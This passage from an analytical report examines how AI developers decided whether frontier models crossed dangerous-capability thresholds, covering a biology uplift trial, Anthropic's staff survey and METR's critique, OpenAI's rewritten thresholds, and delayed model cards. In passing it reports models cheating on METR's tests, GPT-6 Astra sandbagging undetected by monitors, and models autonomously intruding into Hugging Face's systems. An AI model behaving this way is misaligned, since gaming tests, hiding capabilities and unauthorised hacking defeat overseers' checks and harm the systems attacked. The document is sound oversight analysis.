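Other results were more favourable to AI. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% compared with 62.5%. People with AI also completed this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after the measuring exercise, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with AI reached the step.

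To make more use of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. The upper limit of 2.62 isn't comparable to Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, because Anthropic measured the quality of written plans.

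The participants' experience also suggests that the tests overstate how much the models help in practice. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who used AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it increasingly thought it would have helped them.

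Some participants may have used the models badly, since forty percent of those with access to AI never uploaded a picture. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

The trial is most relevant to the biology conclusions for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4, and has no bearing on the hacking conclusions. Its results make it less likely that these models made novices several times as successful at laboratory work, as their high scores might have suggested. The trial can't show whether Anthropic was right to treat Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 differently, because participants could switch freely between models. It offers some indirect support for OpenAI's conclusions about o1-preview and Deep Research, since o1-preview was an older model and Deep Research ran on an early version of o3.

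Participants in the trial also didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process of making a weapon, all of which would make a real attempt harder. On the other hand, a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks, better tools or more skill with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

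The trial began after all of these models had come out, so it can't have been the companies' reason for calling them safe. It also doesn't settle whether o3 was below the High threshold. Hong and colleagues note there is no agreement on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful, and OpenAI's threshold contains no number. If AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed, OpenAI could have placed o3 on either side of the threshold without contradicting the trial.

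## Judgement in place of saturated tests: automated AI research

When a model scores too high on a rule-out test, its developer loses the evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability, without learning whether the model has it. The developer can then stop claiming that the model lacks the ability, write harder tests, or ask people for their judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced this choice in 2026 over the automation of AI research. A model that could do the work of AI researchers might help build more capable models faster than people could check their safety.

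Anthropic set its threshold at a model that could do the entire job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model reached that threshold, Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

### The tests Claude Opus 4.6 passed

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of its automated tests for this threshold were saturated. In one test, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on AI chips. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, more than twice its result with the standard one. In another test, where the mark was a 4-fold speed-up, it made the code for training a language model run 34 times faster.

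The model fell short of the threshold on two tests. The compiler it wrote passed about 66% of the harder checks, and the threshold was 90%. It also solved an average of 21.24 of 45 difficult software problems, and the threshold was half. The compiler result is real evidence of a limit, but the software result is hardly any evidence, because slightly better elicitation could close a gap of 1.3 problems.

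Anthropic could reasonably argue against treating the high scores as proof that the model could replace a researcher. Each task came with a clear goal and an automatic score, whereas a researcher also has to decide what is worth doing and notice when a result is misleading. But the company had no good test of those skills, so it based its determination mainly on a survey of its staff.

### A survey of sixteen staff

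The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic) within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Of the 16 employees who took part, eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It had some reason to, because several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It announced that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

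That was not quite accurate. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the five never directly said that the threshold had not been met. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because the respondent "was clearly answering something different". In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

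The median staff member surveyed thought the model had doubled their productivity, with estimates of the gain ranging from 30% to 700%. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for entry-level work, and it had sometimes finished a week's task in less than a day with some human guidance. But it lost track of large codebases, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and couldn't manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities by itself. These comments are better evidence than the headline result because they describe specific parts of a researcher's job that the model did badly.

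Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone" where the margin to the threshold was unclear, and thought it highly probable that near-future models could cross it. It also expected surveys like this one to become "substantially more ambiguous".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted that the model was close to the threshold but still below it, and thought Anthropic was right to release it, but he objected to the method. He argued that a company can't rule out a capability just by calling it unlikely, and that even a 10% chance is too high to count as ruling it out. He doubted that many employees would answer "over 50%" even about the first model that reached the threshold. He also wondered whether the follow-ups had amounted to reminding people how important it was not to say yes. In his view, Anthropic could not responsibly release a model that deserved the name Claude Opus 5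 without the protections required above the threshold.

### METR's objections

METR was checking a broader claim in Anthropic's Risk Report, that Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups and other unpublished material. METR agreed with the claim, but found that the evidence in the report was not enough to establish it.

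One of its main complaints was that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who believed there was a 30% chance would all have picked this answer, and Anthropic would have reported the same result as if they had believed the chance was zero. Under the earlier example's invented figures, even a company that cared only about its own losses should concede at 30%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting staff give any percentage.

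METR also doubted that staff could judge this well, whatever scale they used. Its randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers had made it sceptical of people's accounts of how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical when people had to estimate the upper limits of a model they hadn't used much.

METR considered the wording a lesser problem. Anthropic had titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it was a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this framing could lead employees to understate what the model could do.

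Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, which can bias a survey just as repeating only unwelcome results biases a test. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. It also considered 16 responses a weak basis for the conclusion. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample and had all said "unlikely" from the start, about 17% of similar staff could still have thought the opposite.

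Two of METR's objections would apply even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, assuming that a model would automate it before, for example, the biology needed for a weapon. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing models with experts in each field. It also pointed out that a model could greatly speed up AI progress without fully replacing researchers. A well-founded "no" to Anthropic's question would therefore not rule out dangerously fast progress, which could happen if the model did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the overall direction.

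METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed largely because it had tested Opus 4.6 on software tasks itself, and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic's unpublished material, which included examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, but would not have persuaded METR on its own.

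The months of public use came after the release, so Anthropic can't have based its February determination on them. They are also an imperfect check on this capability, because a model would probably automate AI research first inside an AI company, with tools and scaffolding that outsiders don't have.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. It let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so suppressing the review would have been conspicuous. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. The veto might have made METR more cautious in what it wrote, although it still called the evidence inadequate.

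METR gave Anthropic two versions of the review on 27 April. In the first, it rated as a significant problem the statement that "none of the participants" thought the model met the threshold. It left this problem out of the second version because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

By then Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR specified that its review did not apply to that model. METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 therefore does not support an inability conclusion about Mythos Preview or the stronger Mythos models that followed.

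### OpenAI's replacement tests

OpenAI responded to saturation by writing new tests. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, says that one of its older tests of AI self-improvement was becoming saturated and that another contained some problems no model could solve under the test conditions.

The new set has five tests. The one closest to everyday research uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In the other four, a model has to speed up code for OpenAI's chips, shorten the training of a small language model, improve an existing open model within five hours, and solve 72 machine-learning problems in the style of public competitions.

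OpenAI determined that all three GPT-5.6 models were below its High threshold for self-improvement. Under its 2025 framework, a model reaches that threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold instead requires the model to replace a researcher entirely.

The GPT-5.6 models solved only some of the debugging tasks. When they had to improve another model, they often relied on a few strategies and couldn't reliably carry out a full training plan. OpenAI also reported METR's judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, would not enable fully automated AI research. But a model could fall well short of full automation and still be as useful as a good assistant, so METR's judgement is weak evidence that Sol was below High.

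METR's conclusion about Sol also depended on judgement. METR had tried to measure how long a software task Sol could complete, but the model cheated so often that METR didn't consider the result robust. According to OpenAI's summary, METR relied instead on other test results and on incident reports that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* also placed the newer versions of Sol and its smaller sibling Luna below High.

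In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reached the same conclusion about a much stronger model. Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI reported that this was below its indicative threshold for High, so the threshold must have been at least 33 bugs. Because the test has so few bugs, a model that solves 32 of them could have a true success rate anywhere between about 63% and 88%.

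OpenAI repeated its argument from July that the model still solved only some of the difficult bugs. But a good mid-career engineer would presumably fail to solve some of them too, so this doesn't show that Astra was less useful than the assistant in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI also noted that doing well at training a small model doesn't show that Astra can run a very large training project. That is true, but then a high score on this test would give OpenAI little reason to concede that Astra was capable, while a low score would support the conclusion that it wasn't.

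The scores may also understate what Astra could do. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without them noticing. Even so, outsiders can examine these tests more easily than the opinions of 16 employees. They can ask whether the bugs are representative, how many attempts the model had, and why OpenAI chose that threshold.

### Where the determinations stand

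Eleven weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI conceded that the model's successor had reached High. The table shows the determinations for these models as of early December 2026.

| Model | Date | Determination on AI research | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Below Anthropic's threshold | Staff survey |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July | Below High | OpenAI's new tests; METR's judgement on Sol |
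| GPT-6 Astra | September | Below High | The same set of tests |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | Below High | Tests designated for the High threshold |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | High | Tests designated for the High threshold |

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to assess the High threshold from others it ran for information. This makes it easier to see which results OpenAI thought mattered. The GPT-6 card made no such distinction for self-improvement.

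OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it was deploying externally at this level, so an unreleased model may have reached it earlier. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for "admitting this rather than dodging". He did not expect the company's extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough if they "mattered most".

The concession probably burdened OpenAI less than a first concession would have, because the company had already tightened its security and begun monitoring Astra models during development over their cyber abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra was also at Critical for cybersecurity.

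The short interval raises some doubt about the September determination, although GPT-6.2 Astra may simply have improved enough to cross the threshold. GPT-6 Astra had missed the mark on the debugging test by at most nine bugs, and perhaps by only one, so OpenAI may have had much less room for error than "does not reach" suggested.

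## Rewriting thresholds and reading them narrowly

Suppose a company will treat a model as dangerous if it can break into well-defended computer systems, and its newest model breaks into one. The company could concede that the model is dangerous, but it could also raise the threshold to "many well-defended systems", or keep the wording and argue that this system wasn't well defended. Either of the last two responses would keep the model below the threshold despite stronger evidence that it is dangerous.

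Companies also have good reasons to revise their thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described its risk levels as "speculative", and the company expected to refine them as research progressed. Staff who wanted a change had to send the Safety Advisory Group the evidence for and against it. OpenAI didn't promise to publish that evidence, so outsiders have to judge a revision by its wording, its timing and the reasons the company gives.

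### OpenAI's thresholds before and after April 2025

OpenAI replaced the 2023 version on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. It cut the number of risk levels from four to two, stopped setting thresholds for several dangers, and reworded most of the thresholds it kept. In the table, "tightened" means a less capable model can now reach the threshold, and "loosened" means a model has to be more capable to reach it or no threshold remains.

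| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, High | High-value exploits against hardened targets, or whole operations from a detailed strategy | Whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automatic discovery and use of "operationally relevant" flaws | Mostly tightened |
| Hacking, Critical | Exploits of every severity "across all software projects", or novel attacks on hardened targets | Exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or novel attacks as before | Tightened |
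| Biology, High: novices | Help that lets someone with basic training create a threat | Much the same, but compared with the tools available in 2021 | Clarified; probably tightened |
| Biology, High: experts | Help that lets an expert develop a novel threat | Counts only at Critical, and only if the threat is "highly dangerous" | Loosened |
| Biology, Critical: the public | Help that lets anyone at all create a known threat | No separate provision | Loosened |
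| AI research, High | Open-ended, novel tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | As useful as a very good mid-career engineer for every OpenAI researcher | Probably loosened |
| AI research, Critical | Fully autonomous research | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months | Loosened |
| Surviving and spreading without human help | Enough for Critical | Under study, with no threshold | Loosened |
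| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Four levels | Under study, with no threshold | Loosened |
| Persuasion | Four levels | Outside the framework | Loosened |

The changes to the hacking threshold count against the idea that OpenAI simply made its thresholds impossible to meet. Taken literally, the old wording on exploits required success against all software. The new wording is still hard to meet, but a model conceivably could.

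The 2021 baseline in biology also makes a "no" harder to defend, because many small improvements since that date eventually add up to a large one. If OpenAI instead compared each model with whatever people already had, including its own previous model, it could conclude every time that the new one added little.

The threshold for AI research, by contrast, became harder to meet. In 2023, a model would have counted as Critical if it could do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. Since 2025, the model has had to be superhuman at AI research or to have sped up progress fivefold for several months. OpenAI calls the speed-up a "lagging indicator", which is fair, because nobody could confirm it until the company had already had several months of the rapid progress that the threshold is meant to warn about.

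The High threshold for AI research also became harder to test. Testers can check whether a model completes a difficult task in OpenAI's code, but they can't tell from a test score whether it helps as much as giving every researcher an extra engineer. GPT-6 Astra fixed most of the research bugs that OpenAI gave it, so it might have been harder to place below the 2023 threshold, although fixing bugs isn't quite the open-ended work that threshold described.

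OpenAI gave reasons for removing thresholds. It said persuasion needs solutions across society and doesn't fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It argued that nuclear weapons require classified knowledge and scarce materials, so it can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also thought it hadn't yet worked out well enough how a self-replicating model would cause harm. These are reasonable arguments about where to spend effort, but without the thresholds, OpenAI no longer has to decide whether a model is dangerous in these ways.

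Persuasion partly returned in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how it complies with Californian and European law. The framework includes "harmful manipulation" among the risks it covers, but describes the company's approach to it as exploratory.

OpenAI said it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in how it carried out the framework. That is plausible, since the 2023 rules allowed it to release any model rated "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. But the change cost outsiders some information. In February 2025 they could see that Deep Research had reached "medium" in hacking. Two months later, OpenAI would have described that model the same way as one that had narrowly missed High, as below the threshold.

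OpenAI weakened two promises about testing. In 2023 it planned to test versions of its models it had trained further for a particular kind of misuse. The 2025 version calls for tests to match the access attackers are likely to have, and gives further training as an example for models that people can download. This makes sense for attackers who can only use a model through OpenAI's servers, but it could understate what a thief with the model's files could do. OpenAI had also promised that independent outsiders would audit its tests. It now offers outside testing when it considers it warranted and feasible.

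OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks. OpenAI also wanted automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. The new wording did little to keep o3 below the biology threshold for helping novices, though the timing invites suspicion. OpenAI had described its models as close to that threshold, which stayed the same or became slightly easier to reach.

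### The clause about rivals

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that a reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim, which OpenAI says is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

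Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at serious misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 70% and still be more protective. It could also argue more easily that the overall risk had barely changed, because attackers could already use the rival's model. If other companies adopted similar clauses, the least careful developer could set the standard for all of them.

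The clause has some logic, because strict filters on one model prevent less harm if an equally dangerous model is available without them, while legitimate users still put up with refusals. But an attacker may not have equally good access to both models, and one might help with something the other does badly. OpenAI would have to rule out both possibilities while it was losing customers to the rival.

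The clause reduces what OpenAI may have to do after conceding that a model has reached High or Critical, but doesn't change what counts as either level. It therefore makes a concession less burdensome for OpenAI and less useful. Another passage in the framework could have a similar effect with fewer conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The passage doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public how much this affected the decision.

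### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic narrowed one of its commitments in May 2025, about a week before it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. The revised Responsible Scaling Policy no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already had access to systems that process the model's files. The change loosened the required protections but did not alter the capability thresholds. It also made it easier for Anthropic to concede that a model might be dangerous enough to need ASL-3 protections, because the company could meet the standard without solving one of the hardest problems in security.

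The February 2026 revision went much further. It loosened the policy considerably by dropping the promise to pause, which Anthropic justified by pointing to its competitors. But it also tightened the policy by requiring regular Risk Reports, so Anthropic must now explain a model's risks even if it finds that the model is below a threshold.

The exact wording of most thresholds therefore matters less at Anthropic than it used to. The threshold for automating AI research is an exception, because it still determines whether outside review is mandatory. Anthropic could avoid that review by making the threshold harder to reach or by reading it narrowly.

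### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 and rated it High in cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. A dispute followed over what the rating required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

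OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company said the model had not shown this autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card.

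OpenAI's framework lists thresholds, risks and safeguards in separate columns of a table. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risks column, where OpenAI explains that a model with long-range autonomy that could also get past its technical restrictions might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column requires protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy.

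OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model without autonomy doesn't need the safeguards if they exist to deal with a danger that requires autonomy. But OpenAI could have written that condition beside the requirement. Its reading is also less convincing because the framework elsewhere lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments that OpenAI can use in a report on safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI could therefore already argue in that report that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't act alone. Under its reading of the table, the same argument would mean that the safeguards weren't required at all.

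The Midas Project also doubted that the model lacked autonomy, because an older and less capable OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies. It also had no threshold, because it was still studying long-range autonomy. OpenAI had conceded that the model had one dangerous capability, then avoided part of what that concession would have required by concluding that the model lacked another, which it couldn't measure well.

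OpenAI has handled similar doubts more cautiously elsewhere. Its governance framework describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It treated ChatGPT agent this way in biology and could have done the same with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The dispute also raised a legal question, because a California law in force since January requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out to Nolan that the law allows a company to change its safety plan but not to violate it. On the text alone, the critics have the better argument. Even if OpenAI was sincere when it later explained what it had meant, it should have settled the meaning before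 it had a model waiting for release.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the Critical threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity but below Critical. Under its framework, a model qualifies as Critical if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", unaided, in many well-defended and critical real systems. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model also qualifies if, told only what the attack should achieve, it can plan a new kind of cyberattack on "hardened targets" and carry it out from start to finish.

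OpenAI used a demanding test to rule out a Critical rating for Sol. It gave Sol a great deal of computing power and several days to look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, and had separate programs check what Sol found. Sol made real progress, including gaining some control over the software it was attacking, but never produced a working exploit of critical severity in software with standard settings. OpenAI concluded that the model still lacked judgement about which leads to pursue and how to turn them into complete attacks.

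Outside testers mostly supported this conclusion. In tests by Irregular, a security company, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges involving current software and hardware. It found some serious, previously unknown flaws but solved none of the nine hardest challenges. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts. The institute judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks, and noted that real networks are usually larger and more complex.

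This was better evidence for a "no" than OpenAI had offered for some earlier models, but it was not conclusive. Even if the nine hardest challenges were independent and equally difficult, nine failures would be compatible with a success rate of about 28%. OpenAI's own test also mostly measured whether Sol could write severe exploits. It provided less evidence on whether the model could plan and carry out a novel attack, which would be enough for Critical by itself.

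On 21 July, twelve days after the system card, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quoted several experts who thought this met the definition of Critical. Johnston considered that the plain reading of the definition because the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident fell short of Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

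Johnston also saw a possible defence for OpenAI. The definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this incident may not have included the most severe. OpenAI could add that two organisations are not "many" systems, and that a website for sharing AI models may not be a critical one. These are good objections to the claim that the models met the definition's requirement about exploits.

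They don't answer the claim about novel attacks, because that part of the definition doesn't mention severity, the number of systems or how critical those systems are. OpenAI's description of the incident supports the critics. The company called it "unprecedented" and said it showed that advanced models can find and use "novel attack paths in real-world systems". OpenAI could still dispute whether the targets were "hardened". The framework doesn't define that word or explain how it differs from "reasonably hardened", which it uses for High.

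OpenAI's governance framework, published two months before the incident, repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. It adds examples that sound much like the incident, including finding and exploiting unknown flaws without help, directing a whole campaign, and working from start to finish without people. But the examples for High, the level below, include technically novel exploits and long campaigns with a goal, so OpenAI could cite the same document to support a High rating.

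OpenAI's strongest defence of Sol's rating came later, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which reported that the unreleased model had driven most of the intrusion and that Sol had played a smaller part. Many copies of the models had also pooled their work, and OpenAI thought this had let them do far more than one copy could alone. This account makes the incident weaker evidence about Sol. It helps the unreleased model less, because an attacker could also run many copies, and under the framework testers are meant to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of a model.

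The models' reduced safeguards during the test are also a weak defence. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse so that it could measure what they could do, as its framework calls for when assessing capability.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had met the definition. On 28 July it promised to consider the incident under the framework with its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. On 7 August it said it had rated its previous models, including Sol, as High rather than Critical. It didn't explain how the incident had affected that assessment or respond to the critics' reading. Its 26 August summary of the investigation gave neither model a rating. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and called it the first model to receive that designation, which implies that OpenAI had not rated the unreleased model as Critical.

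Sol's rating is defensible, but the case that the unreleased model should have been rated Critical is considerably stronger, and OpenAI has published no detailed argument against it. OpenAI deactivated that model, encrypted its files and restricted researchers' access, which are some of the precautions a Critical rating would have called for. It described the model as a research prototype that it never intended to release, but the framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it.

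The incident also weakened OpenAI's earlier argument about autonomy. Johnston told Nolan that a model able to do this clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards against misalignment were. It doesn't follow that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. But OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not been running its monitors of models' reasoning on these tests, although it used them widely elsewhere. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the unreleased model could do. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

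### The promised rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and to reflect what future models could do. It also said it intended to involve outside organisations. The Next Web called this a rewrite, a somewhat stronger term than OpenAI's.

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but its September announcement about Astra still relied on the April 2025 version. It does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes how the company protects its models during research, internal use and release. OpenAI was still rating new models as High or Critical that month.

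OpenAI had no model at the Critical level when it defined that level in 2023 or when it revised the definition in 2025. It now sells models that it has rated Critical, so any change to the definition or the required safeguards in the delayed rewrite could directly affect the cost of those models.

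## Late, thin and missing safety documents

Outsiders found most of the weaknesses described so far by reading what the companies had published. Righetti could question the rating of o1-preview because OpenAI had released the model's test scores, and the Midas Project could dispute OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex by comparing it with the company's framework. Critics had no such material when Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Google published no model card for three weeks, and the first one was six pages long.

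### What publication makes possible

Documentation reduces risk only indirectly, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out. It lets other people know what the tests found and where they fell short. If a company publishes its reasoning at or before launch, an outsider who spots a mistake can report it while the company can still hold the model back, add filters or limit access.

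If a model card comes three weeks late, many people will already be using the model by the time anyone can check the conclusion. The company can still add filters to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. If the company publishes no card, outsiders have no argument to check. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, complained after the Gemini launch that nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had run any safety tests. A very short card may state only that the model is below a threshold, leaving out how many attempts the model had, what tools it used and how human experts did on the same questions.

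A safety report that is published promptly may still not be checked promptly. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues were still consulting three reports from that spring. Publishing a report three weeks late makes little difference to a study like theirs, but it matters if the report contains a mistake that a specialist would notice on the first day.

### Five releases in 2025

| Model | Release | Document | Gap | Contents | Company's explanation |
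|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February | System card, 25 February | 23 days | Detailed scores and a warning about biology | None reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | Model card, 16 April; longer report, 27 June | 22 days; 94 days | Six pages with little on safety tests; chemical and biological scores by June | The March version was a preview |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April | Model card at release | None | About as brief as Google's April card | None reported |
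| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | No system card planned | No card | No card | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | Model card, 20 August | 42 days | Brief, with scores on tests of dangerous knowledge | No answer when Fortune asked in July |

OpenAI has the best excuse in the case of GPT-4.1. *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* quotes a spokesperson saying that the model would get no separate system card because it was not at the frontier. OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks, and if a stronger model is below a threshold, a weaker one probably is too. That reasoning holds only if the weaker model isn't better at some dangerous task. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, noted that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model whose risks it had rated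 below the level that would block release. OpenAI did not say whether the improvement had changed that rating.

xAI left them with even less. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a card existed and got no reply. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote on X that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered whether the tests would have shown a need for more safeguards. For six weeks, outsiders had only Hendrycks's word that the tests had taken place.

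### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies promised to publish reports on all significant new public models that were more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. The reports were to cover safety tests, important limitations, effects on society and the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Companies could leave out details of dangerous capabilities if disclosing those details would be irresponsible. In October 2023 Google also accepted a voluntary G7 code of conduct, which included a more general promise to report what its systems could and couldn't do.

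At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, xAI and other companies promised to be open about their risk assessments. Google was also supposed to explain any part that governments and other outsiders played in them. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe an exception for information that would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies were still meant to share such details with their home governments.

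The White House promise seemed to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google was advertising the model as the leader on common benchmarks. On 2 April Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still published none.

In its defence, Google said the March version was an experimental release, or preview, rather than one for general availability. It planned a fuller technical report for the final version and said it would publish such reports "once per model family". It called any suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate".

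The promises set no deadline, which partly supports this defence. A company might also reasonably avoid writing a long report on a trial version it expects to replace within weeks. But an attacker can use a trial version too, and Google had put this one in two of its public products, with some limits on use, and was offering the model widely to American college students. A company could also use this argument to avoid publishing at all. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's own list, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that Google released that model only as an experiment.

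Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April card "meager" and noted that it lacked results from attempts to draw out dangerous answers, such as instructions for biological weapons. Google's May version added the corrected AI research score discussed earlier, and its June report added the chemical and biological scores that Reed and colleagues later examined.

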